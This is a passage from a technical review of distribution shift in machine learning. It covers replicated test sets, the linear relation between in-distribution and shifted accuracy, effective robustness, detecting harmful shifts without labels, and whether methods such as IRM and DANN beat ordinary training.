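| Most often selected images | 93% | +2.1 points |

All three sets contained correctly labelled images, yet average accuracy varied by 14 points between them.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced much of the drop to the matching. Only about ten workers had judged each image, so the measured frequencies were noisy. The researchers compare this to matching fair coins with coins that always land heads. If someone flips 10,240 fair coins ten times each, about ten will land heads every time. These ten look just like the rigged coins, but in another ten flips they will average five heads. Similarly, some of the Flickr images that seemed as clear as ImageNet's had scored well with their ten workers only by chance.

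When Engstrom and colleagues showed the images to 40 new workers each, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. After correcting for this difference, they estimated that only 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained, give or take 1.5.

Another explanation is that many images show several objects but have only one official label. In *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) report that about 48% of the new images have more than one valid label, compared with 16% of the originals. When they accepted any valid label, the drop for 315 models shrank from 6–14 points to 0–11. However, the labels came from two separate relabelling projects, and an earlier count of 1,000 images from each set found much closer rates of 34.4% and 30.0%. If the people who relabelled the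 new images accepted extra labels more readily, that alone would shrink the drop.

This debate is about how much accuracy drops. Harder or more cluttered images are still a distribution shift, and the models kept their ranking under it.

### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues examined whether the pattern extends beyond replicated test sets. They trained and tested more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. Each point in their plots is one model, with accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the shifted data on the vertical axis.

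Both axes use the probit transformation, Φ⁻¹, which converts an accuracy into a position on a standard normal curve. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 97.7% becomes about 2. Without it, a straight line eventually gives impossible predictions. The line that Recht and colleagues fitted to CIFAR-10, for instance, would give any model below 43% on the original test a negative score on the new one. On the transformed axes, the relation is

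Φ⁻¹(accuracy after) = u × Φ⁻¹(accuracy before) + v

where u and v depend on the shift. R² measures how much of the variation between models the line accounts for, with 1 for a perfect fit.

| Shift | R² |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to a second replication, CIFAR-10.2 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet to its replication | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 with simulated fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images to later years, worst region | 0.984 |
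| Animal photographs to new cameras, pretrained networks | 0.881 |
| The same, networks without pretraining | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 with random pixel noise | 0.44 |

Changing a model's size, its settings, its training time or the number of training examples generally moved it along the line, not off it.

Recht and colleagues had already offered a simple account of how such a line could arise. Suppose each model has a skill s, each image has a difficulty τ, and the model classifies the image correctly with probability Φ(s − τ). If difficulty is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the model's accuracy is

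Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

This is linear in s on the probit scale, so models' accuracies on any two such test sets also lie on a line when plotted on that scale. If σ is 1 in both sets and the new images are harder by 0.5 on average, a model with 90% accuracy falls to 82% and one with 70% falls to 57%. The weaker model loses more percentage points, as in the replications.

This account assumes that a single number describes each model's skill and that the same images are hard for all models. The relation can fail when models with equal accuracy rely on different features. Miller and colleagues found no clear linear relation on the tumour-detection task from WILDS, where the new hospital stained and scanned its tissue differently. Among models with 95% accuracy at the original hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Averaging each model over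 ten training runs didn't remove the variation.

Random pixel noise is another exception. It changes each pixel independently, whereas neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to vary together. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same covariance as the photographs, R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93. That fits their theory for linear classifiers, in which accuracies before and after a shift follow a line if the shift keeps the shape of the data's variation and otherwise moves the data in a random direction. With many inputs, a random direction affects all the classifiers almost equally. A shift that reverses a shortcut doesn't meet this condition, because it changes a feature that some models have learned to use.

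### Height above the line

If accuracy after a shift mostly follows accuracy before it, a higher score on shifted data may only mean that a model is better in general. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) therefore defined effective robustness as a model's height above the line:

ρ(f) = acc_after(f) − β(acc_before(f))

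Here β is the accuracy after the shift, as predicted by the line fitted to ordinary models. The table applies this to two of their hypothetical models, using the ImageNet line that Recht and colleagues fitted in plain percentages: new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before | 80% | 90% |
| Accuracy after | 75% | 76% |
| Accuracy the line predicts | 68.6% | 79.7% |
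| Effective robustness | +6.4 points | −3.7 points |

On a plot, A would be above the line and B below it. A is more robust than expected from its original accuracy, but B is still the better choice for someone who only wants correct answers after the shift.

A model's effective robustness can rise even when its accuracy falls on both the original and the shifted data. Suppose a model scores 80% on the original images and 68.6% on the new ones, exactly on the trend line. If someone replaces half of its answers with random guesses, its scores fall to about 40% and 34%. Judging by the weakest models that Recht and colleagues tested, an ordinary model with 40% on the original images would score about 28% on the new ones, so the altered model is about six points above the trend. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in a model's accuracy on the shifted data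 when a developer applies a method to it. On one set of video frames, networks trained to resist tiny malicious changes to images had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but for the standard network that Taori and colleagues examined, such training lowered accuracy on the shifted frames by an average of 8.5 points.

Few of the 204 ImageNet models tested did much better on natural shifts than their accuracy before the shift predicted. The main exceptions were trained on much more data, and even they beat the prediction by only about one to two percentage points on the ImageNet replication. Extra data didn't always help, as one network trained on 300 million images did slightly worse than predicted.

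### Why image–caption models rose above it

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, was a clearer exception. OpenAI trained it on 400 million captioned images from the web, and it classifies a picture by comparing the picture with phrases such as "a photo of a payphone". CLIP models lost about 6 points of accuracy on the ImageNet replication, while most ImageNet models lost about 12.

*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) considers five explanations for CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, the kind of images, learning from language, the phrases used at test time, and the contrastive loss, which teaches a network to match each image with its own caption. Earlier experiments had largely ruled out the number of images, because training on random subsets of the same data lowered accuracy but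 left models on the same line relating accuracy before the shift to accuracy after it.

To test the effect of language, researchers recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet training images. They trained one set of networks on the images with captions and another on the same images with class labels. Both sets fell on roughly the same line relating accuracy before the shift to accuracy after it, far below CLIP. Starting with CLIP's trained language component raised accuracy but not effective robustness, which is accuracy after the shift beyond what the line predicts.

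They also did the reverse, keeping web images but removing most of the language. They trained a network on about 15 million Flickr images without their captions, then taught it ImageNet's classes with 1.7 million of those images, labelled by searching the captions for class names. This network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on shifted test sets. A CLIP model trained on all the images and captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%, so the two had similar effective robustness.

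The experiments did not support the remaining explanations either. Changing the test phrases raised effective robustness only when it lowered accuracy, much as mixing in random guesses would. Networks trained on ImageNet with other contrastive losses stayed close to the line.

Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP's robustness came from more diverse training data. Their experiments are good evidence that the source of the images matters, but they didn't vary diversity on its own. Also, neither CLIP nor the Flickr network had trained on ImageNet's own training set, so they had no special advantage on the original ImageNet test that they could lose on a new one. Similarly, Miller and colleagues found that ImageNet networks used to classify CIFAR-10 images without further training lost less accuracy on the CIFAR-10 replication than networks trained on CIFAR-10 did.

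The benefit can also disappear when developers adapt a pretrained network to a task. In Miller and colleagues' experiments, networks pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on CIFAR-10 or satellite images had higher accuracy before and after the shift, but they stayed on the same line as networks without pretraining. On animal photographs, the pretrained networks followed a different line. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's varied camera angles help a network handle new camera positions, but are of little use for satellite images, which are all taken from directly overhead.

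### When better models do worse

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong labels can reverse the relation, so that models with higher accuracy before a shift have lower accuracy after it. A network that fits every training example must also fit the mislabelled ones, which it can do only by using details unrelated to the class. These nuisance features may do little harm on familiar data, but a shift can change many of them at once and make the network less accurate.

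Their theorem for linear classifiers shows how the harm adds up across nuisance features. Suppose a classifier puts an example in the positive class if its score is above zero, and a correctly classified example has a score of 1. The classifier gives each nuisance feature a weight of 0.1, and the shift changes each feature by 1 on average in the direction that lowers the score, with a standard deviation of 1. Five such features lower the score by 0.5 on average, so the example is usually still classified correctly. Twenty lower it by 2 on average, and the theorem then gives an error probability of at least 92%. This assumes that the shift's net effect is to move the score toward the wrong class. In this example, the same shift would help the classifier with cases from the negative class.

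Sanyal and colleagues tested the idea on more than 400 networks that classified satellite images. In the training data, the region partly predicted the label, and the researchers had added 50% label noise. Among networks that fitted every training label, those with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse on the shifted test. When the labels were clean, networks with higher in-distribution accuracy did better on the shifted test. The same was true, but more weakly, of networks that were trained on noisy labels and did not fit every label.

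A noise rate of 50% is extreme, and on coloured handwritten digits, accuracy before and after the shift stayed positively related at low noise rates. The result therefore applies more to badly labelled data than to typical benchmarks. Collecting more data of the same quality may not help. In a simulation with noisy labels, larger training sets raised accuracy before the shift but lowered it afterwards, because they contained more wrong labels for the model to memorise.

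### Groups inside the average

The relation can hold for a whole test set yet fail for most of the people in it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed OODSelect, which searches shifted test sets for subsets where the relation fails. Some of the best chest X-ray models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another, according to MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*.

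An invented example shows how this can happen. Model A is better than model B at the first hospital, and both move to a second one:

| Patients at the second hospital | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Three quarters of them | 78% | 80% |
| The other quarter | 90% | 70% |
| All patients | 81% | 77.5% |

A's large lead in the smaller group outweighs its deficit in the larger one, so comparing averages would favor A even though most patients would do better with B.

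A search through enough subsets will find some reversals by chance. But Salaudeen and colleagues report that the cases in the subsets they found have something recognisable in common, which makes the finding more worrying. It also weakens an argument people have drawn from accuracy on the line, namely that harmful shortcuts must be rare because better models usually do better after a shift.

### From one shifted test to another

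A model that does well on one shifted test won't necessarily do well on others. Taori and colleagues found that effective robustness to artificial corruptions, such as blur and noise, had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on the ImageNet replication. For malicious changes to images, the correlation was −0.05.

Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, asked the same question about language models. They further trained models from two open families, OPT and OLMo2, on small samples from one of two datasets for judging whether one sentence follows from another. At several points during training, they tested each model on seven other datasets for the same task.

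Scores on two shifted tests may rise together because the model is getting better at the task. To remove this effect, the researchers predicted each shifted score from the in-distribution score and subtracted the prediction from the actual score. They then calculated how these differences correlated between pairs of tests. This measure resembles effective robustness, except that it compares stages of one model's training instead of different models.

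There was no overall pattern. Accuracy on the same two tests could be positively correlated for one model and negatively correlated for another, and larger models were no more consistent. One version of OPT with 30 billion parameters scored 86.0% on one shifted test and 49.7% on another, where guessing gives 50%.

Several of OPT's scores were close to guessing throughout. Differences between such scores are mostly noise, which makes a stable correlation unlikely. The study also covers only one task and models with at most 32 billion parameters, so it doesn't show whether much larger models behave the same way. Still, it gives developers good reason to use more than one shifted test.

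### When a developer can rely on the relation

In-distribution accuracy is most useful for choosing between models that differ clearly in accuracy, were trained on the same reasonably clean data, and will face a mild shift, such as new images collected in a similar way. It is less reliable when the training data contain a strong shortcut, when a new site uses different equipment, or when the model will be used for years, because rankings can change over time. A comparison on one measure also may not hold for others, since a model's AUROC can carry over to a new hospital when its fairness does not.

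Accuracy before a shift is little help in choosing between models with similar scores. In *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ho, Vo and colleagues (2025) compared 3,000 variants of the vision transformer, a common type of image network, on eight shifted test sets. Within the groups they compared, in-distribution accuracy varied by 1.39 points on average. After the shifts, the range averaged 3.80 points and reached 11.85 on one test. They extracted all the variants from three large trained networks, so separately trained models might vary by a different amount. Even a very strong relation across models from 20% to 80% accuracy can't reliably rank two that differ by half a point. For example, PNASNet scored 0.4 points higher than NASNet on the original ImageNet test but no higher on the new one.

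A good ranking also doesn't tell a developer how accurate the chosen model will be. The slope and height of the line differ from shift to shift, so someone has to test at least a few models on labelled data from the new distribution to find them. Those tests can also show whether the models' accuracies follow a line at all. With 200 labelled cases, the standard error of each model's accuracy is at most about 3.5 percentage points. That is too imprecise to separate models with similar accuracy, but precise enough to show that a tumour detector's accuracy has fallen from 95% to 50%.

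## Detecting a harmful shift before the labels arrive

A bank may wait years to learn which loans end in default, and a hospital may confirm a diagnosis weeks after a model predicts it. Until then, developers can watch only the inputs and the model's own outputs. They might want to know whether the distribution has changed, whether a particular input is unlike the training data, or whether the model has become less accurate. The answers can differ, as these examples from a hospital show:

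| Event | Input distribution changed? | Unusual individual inputs? | Model less accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff adopt new ward codes, which the model ignores | Yes | Yes | No |
| Older patients, on whom the model does worse, go from 20% of cases to 70% | Yes | No | Yes |
| One child comes to a hospital for adults | Hardly | Yes | Hardly |
| Doctors adopt new criteria for the diagnosis | No | No | Yes |

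### Testing whether the inputs have changed

A two-sample test checks whether two samples differ more than samples from the same distribution usually would. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is a common choice for a single number, such as a blood value. It compares the shares of old and new cases that fall below each possible value and finds the largest gap. If 60% of old values and 45% of new ones are below 0.3, the gap at 0.3 is 15 percentage points. The p-value is the probability of getting a largest gap at least as big as the one observed if the distribution had not changed.

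With many inputs, some tests will raise an alarm by chance. Testing each pixel of a 784-pixel image at the 5% level would produce about 39 false alarms on average. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the 5% by the number of tests, so each pixel needs a p-value below about 0.00006 to raise an alarm.

Other tests compare all the input features at once. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) checks whether cases are more similar to others in their own sample than to cases in the other sample. A developer can also train a domain classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, like the one used to estimate importance weights, and test it on held-out cases. If nothing has changed, the classifier will be right about half the time. With 1,000 held-out cases, an accuracy of 55% is more than three standard errors above chance.

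In *Failing Loudly* (2018), Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton compared such tests on two sets of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10. They added noise, rotated or shifted images, made malicious changes, or removed examples of one class, and varied how many images they changed. Some tests used the raw pixels, and others used a compressed version of each image, such as the image classifier's list of class probabilities. The table gives the share of shifts that each test detected.

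| What the test used | 100 new images | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels, one test per pixel value | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| The classifier's class probabilities, one test per class | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| The classifier's predicted classes | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| A domain classifier | 21% | 51% | 67% |

Testing the class probabilities worked best overall. Any developer with a classifier already has these probabilities. They condense hundreds or thousands of pixel values into ten numbers, so the Bonferroni correction reduces the test's power much less. Lipton and colleagues had shown that changes in a classifier's outputs can reveal label shift, and Rabanser and colleagues found that they also reveal many other kinds of shift.

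A detected shift isn't necessarily harmful. With ten class probabilities and samples of 100 cases each, the largest gap has to reach about 24 points to trigger an alarm. With 10,000 cases each, 2.4 points is enough, so a company with heavy traffic may constantly get alarms about trivial changes. Rabanser and colleagues even detected a shift between MNIST's own training and test images, partly because the sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right. In another experiment, they trained a classifier on photographs of objects taken from one range of angles and used it on photographs taken from the opposite range. The test clearly detected the change, but the classifier's accuracy did not drop.

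One way to separate harmful shifts from harmless ones is to have a person label the images that the domain classifier most confidently identifies as new, then check the model's predictions on those. This took 100 to 1,000 times fewer labels than labelling the whole sample. These images have changed the most, though, so the model may be much less accurate on them than on all new images.

### Judging one input at a time

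A test that compares whole samples can miss a few unusual inputs. Rabanser and colleagues found that shifts were hard to detect when they affected only 10% of images, and suggested looking for individual outliers instead. One simple method flags an input if the model's highest class probability is below a threshold.

Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, use a traffic-sign detector for European cars to show what out-of-distribution detection has to catch. A Chinese sign is outside the conditions the car was designed for. A rare European sign is within them, but the detector may have seen too few examples to learn it. The detector may also have failed to learn a sign that was well represented in training, because its developers chose the settings with the best overall score. Comparing that sign with the training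 data would reveal nothing unusual.

When strange inputs are rare, false alarms can far outnumber correct ones. Suppose a method flags 90% of strange images and 1% of ordinary ones, and one image in 10,000 is strange. Among a million images, it correctly flags 90 and wrongly flags about 10,000, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct. A car that braked at every alarm would be unusable, but one that only saved the flagged images for later labelling might benefit.

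### Watching the error rate

If correct answers arrive soon after each prediction, a developer can monitor errors directly. Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection*, proposed the drift detection method (DDM), which has four steps:

1. After i labelled cases, calculate the error rate so far, pᵢ, and its standard error, sᵢ = √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/i).
2. Keep the values from the moment when pᵢ + sᵢ was lowest, and call them p_min and s_min.
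3. When pᵢ + sᵢ reaches p_min + 2s_min, issue a warning and start saving cases.
4. When it reaches p_min + 3s_min, declare drift and train a new model on the saved cases.

Suppose a model gets 10% of its first 1,000 cases wrong, so s_min is about 0.95 percentage points. The warning level is then 11.9% and the drift level 12.8%. If the true error rate jumps to 20% and errors arrive at exactly that rate, the detector reaches the warning level after 106 more cases and the drift level 239 cases after the jump. If the jump comes after 10,000 stable cases instead, it takes about 640 cases to reach the drift level, because the new errors are averaged with a longer record of low error.

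DDM's thresholds are also less strict than they look. Because pᵢ + sᵢ already includes one standard error, a rise in the error rate of about one standard error triggers a warning, and this will often happen by chance over a long run.

Gama and colleagues tested DDM on Australian electricity prices, using a decision tree to predict whether the price would be above or below its recent average. On the last day, the tree's error rate was 18.7% when trained on all the data and 10.4% when trained on data chosen using DDM. But that day had only 48 half-hour periods, so the error count fell only from 9 to 5. On the last week, using DDM reduced the error rate from 23.5% to 19.9%.

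*Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) introduced ADWIN, which averages over a window of recent cases so that older cases don't dilute the effect of a shift. ADWIN drops the older part of the window when it differs from the newer part by more than chance would explain, so the window grows while nothing changes and shrinks after a shift. Bifet and Gavaldà also proved limits on the rates of false alarms and missed changes.

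Every monitor has to trade speed against false alarms. Consider a simple one that checks 100 labelled cases a week, for a model with a normal error rate of 10%:

| Alarm if at least | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect a rise to 20% | To detect a rise to 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 errors | 14 weeks | 1.1 weeks | 5 weeks |
| 18 errors | 2 years | 1.4 weeks | 20 weeks |
| 21 errors | 24 years | 2.3 weeks | 2.6 years |

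The strict rule delays detection of a large jump by little more than a week, but it delays detection of a small one by years. These delays don't include the wait for labels, so if outcomes take six months to become known, every detection comes six months later.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Some methods use a model's confidence to estimate its accuracy on unlabelled cases. The simplest averages the model's highest class probability for each case. This estimate is correct if the model is well calibrated on the new data, but calibration often fails after a shift.

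*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC), which estimates accuracy from a model's confidence scores even if those scores aren't correct probabilities. Suppose a model is 90% accurate on held-out data from the training distribution. The developer finds the confidence level that 90% of those cases exceed, perhaps 0.7. If only 75% of the new cases exceed 0.7, the estimated accuracy is 75%. This assumes that the share of cases above the threshold still matches the model's accuracy after the shift.

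Another approach is to train two models on the same data from different random starting points and estimate the error rate as the share of new cases on which they disagree. This fails if both models make the same mistakes, which can happen when they have learned the same shortcut.

Garg and colleagues compared the methods on many datasets, after calibrating the models on data from the training distribution. The table gives the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points.

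| Shift | Average confidence | Disagreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet to its replication and similar natural shifts | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Satellite images to later years and other regions | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Amazon reviews by new writers | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Living things, same subtypes as in training | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new subtypes | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |

ATC was the most accurate in all five cases, but its error was much larger for new subtypes, such as dog breeds missing from training. Unfortunately, developers most need the estimate for new populations.

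Confidence can also mislead when a model keeps predicting the same class. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, therefore recommend a score, the nuclear norm, that also rewards variety in the predictions. With ten equally common classes, a fully confident model scores 1 if it predicts each class equally often, but 0.32 if it labels every image a dog. The score can penalise a good model if most of the new images really are dogs, and the authors acknowledge that severe class imbalance may limit such methods.

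### Results on 29 datasets

A developer choosing between models only needs to know how they rank by accuracy. In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether ten label-free methods could rank models correctly, using 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets. A rank correlation of 1 means a method ordered the models perfectly, and −1 means it reversed the order. The table shows two of the more successful methods and how many of the ten exceeded 0.7. The agreement method builds on the finding that how often models agree on shifted data tends to be linearly related to how often they agree on the original data, much as their accuracies are.

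| Test data | ATC | Agreement between models | Methods above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with artificial corruptions | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| ImageNet replication | 0.99 | 1.00 | 5 |
| Satellite images, later years and other regions | 0.96 | 0.86 | 4 |
| Animal photographs from new cameras | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Tumour images from a new hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
| Waterbirds on land | 0.22 | 0.47 | 1 |
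| Chest X-rays of ill women | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

At least half the methods exceeded 0.7 on only eight of the 29 datasets. They did best on artificial corruptions, which earlier researchers had used most often to test them, so published results probably made the methods look more reliable than they are.

The methods did worst on small groups affected by shortcuts. Yu and colleagues suggest that overconfidence is the cause. In the CelebA photographs, for example, models have learned to associate blond hair with women, so they confidently classify blond men as not blond. When Yu and colleagues treated each class of another dataset as its own group, without a strong shortcut, the five methods they tried had average correlations of 0.64 to 0.79.

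The choice of test data probably contributed too. One method, which had a correlation of −0.96 on Waterbirds, gives a model a better score if its mix of predicted classes resembles the mix in the original data. But every bird in this test group is a waterbird, so a perfect model would predict only waterbirds and get a poor score.

### Harmful shifts in pretrained tabular models

Tabular foundation models, such as prior-fitted networks (PFNs), need no further training, so methods that train extra copies of a model don't suit them. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) introduces a monitor for these models called CALD. It briefly adjusts the last part of the model to stay correct on a labelled reference set while contradicting the model's original predictions on a new, unlabelled batch.

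On familiar data, the model can't easily reverse its predictions on the batch without making mistakes on similar cases in the reference set. On unfamiliar data, it can reverse them more easily, so the loss on the reference set is lower. CALD first repeats the procedure on 50 familiar batches to estimate the normal range of that loss. It then raises an alarm if the loss for a new batch is among the lowest 5%.

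Nguyen and colleagues tested CALD on 14 datasets and compared it with 15 other detectors. They counted a shift as harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 points. These are averages of their results over the seven harmful and seven harmless shifts:

| Monitor | Alarms on harmful shifts | No alarm on harmless shifts |
|---|---|---|
| CALD with the model TabICL | 95% | 57% |
| CALD with the model TabPFN | 77% | 47% |
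| Highest class probability | 95% | 45% |
| GradOrth, which uses the model's gradients | 76% | 64% |
| MMD | 94% | 17% |

MMD raised an alarm at almost any change. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that CALD offers the best trade-off, but its lead is small. With TabICL, all of its advantage over the highest class probability comes from a single dataset, on which accuracy rose by 9.4 points after the shift. Without that dataset, the rates at which the two methods correctly raised no alarm are 50% and 52%. Some of the "false" alarms may have been useful, since two of the shifts counted as harmless lowered accuracy by about 4.5 points.

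Nguyen and colleagues also explain why a monitor of this kind can't track harm perfectly. If the rule stays the same, accuracy drops only when more cases fall where the model makes mistakes. The monitor works from the inputs, so it also responds to movement among cases the model gets right.

### What no label-free method can do

All these methods can fail when the rule P(Y|X) changes, because such a change can leave the unlabelled data exactly the same. Garg and colleagues proved more generally that, without assumptions about the classifier, its accuracy can be determined from unlabelled data only if the assumptions about the shift leave a single possible P(Y|X).

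In the flu-like outbreak described in the section on label shift, the share of patients flagged by the model rose from 13.5% to 39%. Under label shift, 40% of patients are now ill, and the model misses 10% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, so its accuracy is 93%. Under covariate shift, a third of the flagged patients are healthy and about 1% of the unflagged patients are ill, so its accuracy is 86%. The inputs are identical in both cases, so no method that estimates accuracy from them alone can be right in both.

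Better assumptions improve accuracy estimates. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* presents a method that lets the label and a few inputs change together. On real datasets with natural shifts, its estimates had up to 66% less error than those of standard methods. But someone who knows the field still has to judge whether the assumption is plausible.

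### Labels, local knowledge and a rule for acting

The most reliable safeguard is to get correct labels quickly for a small random sample of cases. A hospital could ask a specialist to review 100 predictions a week, enough to detect a doubling of the error rate within a week or two. The sample has to be random because the labels that arrive first can be misleading. A loan can default within months but takes years to reach the end of its term, so a bank that counted only early outcomes would greatly overestimate its default rate.

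Label-free alarms are still useful for deciding when to collect more labels and which examples to label. Staff can often interpret an alarm faster than someone running a statistical test, because they may know that the hospital bought a new scanner last week or that a laboratory changed its units.

Hodge and colleagues recommend deciding before deployment how to respond to an alarm, including what to do immediately, how to assess the effect of the problem and how to correct it. A hospital's plan should also include who may switch the model off. Michigan, for example, switched off its sepsis alerts.

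US guidance for medical devices is also moving toward monitoring performance after sale. HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices* reports that, under draft guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), manufacturers should generally have a plan for this. According to Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, the plan would cover data collection, possible causes of performance changes, such as changed inputs, and corrective action. The FDA later asked the public how best to detect and manage declining performance, but Covington's *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real World Evaluation of AI Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) notes that the request did not signal any proposed or final expectations. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* lists new frameworks for evaluating devices in real use among the FDA's priorities for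 2026 and says they are still to come.

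## Do methods built for shift beat ordinary training?

Researchers have developed many training methods for data that will change. In large comparisons, most have done no better than carefully tuned ordinary training.

A domain is one source of data, such as a hospital, a country or a period of years. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, sort methods partly by what the developer has from the new domain. Transfer learning uses labelled examples from it, and domain adaptation uses unlabelled inputs. Domain generalisation uses neither, so the developer has to learn from differences between several training domains. Each method also needs something to stay the same:

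| Method | What has to stay the same | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Domain-adversarial training | The distribution of some useful features | The illness is more common at the new hospital |
| Invariant risk minimisation | The best prediction from some set of features | A shortcut works in every training domain but not in the new one |
| Using only causal inputs | The effect of the recorded causes | An unrecorded cause becomes more common |
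| Test-time adaptation | The rule, once the model has adjusted to the new inputs | Doctors adopt new diagnostic criteria |

Domain-adversarial training (DANN) trains a second network to predict the domain from the first network's features, and trains the first network to make those predictions fail. A related method, CORAL, matches the averages and covariances of the features across domains. Matching can do harm when outcome frequencies differ between domains. Suppose 10% of patients are ill at one hospital and 40% at another. If the features have the same distribution at both, the model predicts illness equally often at both, so its error rates at the two hospitals add up to at least 30 percentage points, even if the original inputs identify every ill patient.

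### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, use the example of telling cows from camels. If 90% of cows stand on grass in one country's pictures and 80% in another's, the varying link suggests that grass is a shortcut. Their method, IRM, looks for features from which the same predictor is best in every training domain. The exact problem is hard to solve, so in practice they minimise

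Σₑ [ Rₑ(f) + λ · (slope of Rₑ(w · f) at w = 1)² ]

where Rₑ(f) is the expected error of predictor f in domain e. The slope shows whether making all the predictions slightly larger or smaller would reduce the error in that domain. A larger λ puts more weight on this check, and λ = 0 gives ordinary training.

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) analyses cases with two clues. In the animal example, these are shape and background, and cows (labelled +1) and camels (labelled −1) are equally common. The loss is half the squared difference between prediction and label.

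IRM succeeds when shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in every country, while background does so 90% of the time in one training country and 80% in the other. With labels of +1 and −1, the best prediction from shape alone is ±0.5 in both training countries, but the best prediction from background alone is ±0.8 in one and ±0.6 in the other. IRM therefore discards the background, while ordinary training relies on it. In a new country where the background is right only 10% of the time, ordinary training is wrong 90% of the time and IRM is still wrong only 25% of the time.

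The practical version fails when shape is right 90% of the time and background 80% and 75%. These are the losses:

| | First training country | Second training country | New country, background right 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM with only the slope check | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The slope check is too weak here. A predictor that uses only shape passes it, and so does one that predicts ±0.96 when the clues agree and ±0.29 when they disagree. The method selects the second because it has a lower training loss. The second also passes the check in the new country, so adding more training countries of this kind wouldn't help. All three predictors would still identify the same animal in every picture, but the harm to their confidence matters if someone uses the predictions as probabilities.

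### DomainBed and the rule for choosing a model

Methods like IRM have extra settings, such as λ, that a developer usually has to choose without labels from the new domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) introduced a test called DomainBed to compare nine methods, including ordinary training, under three rules for choosing the settings. They used seven image datasets, hid one domain at a time, tried 20 random settings per method and repeated everything three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

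The first rule picks the model with the best accuracy on held-out images from the training domains. The second leaves out each training domain in turn and picks the settings that do best on the omitted domains. The third, called an oracle, uses labelled images from the test domain, which a developer wouldn't normally have.

| Average accuracy | Training domains | Omitted domains | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
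| All seven datasets: ordinary training | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| All seven datasets: IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |
| All seven datasets: DANN | 66.4% | 61.2% | 68.2% |
| All seven datasets: CORAL | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| Coloured MNIST: ordinary training | 52.0% | 34.2% | 58.5% |
| Coloured MNIST: IRM | 51.8% | 36.3% | 70.2% |

No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average under any rule. On Coloured MNIST, however, IRM beat it by almost 12 points with the oracle and had no advantage with the first rule. The colour of a handwritten digit in this dataset is a shortcut for predicting the label, but the link between them changes between domains. A network that ignores colour does worse on images from domains where colour is useful, so the first rule tends to reject it. On the other six datasets, IRM was 1.8 points behind ordinary training on average, even with the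 oracle.

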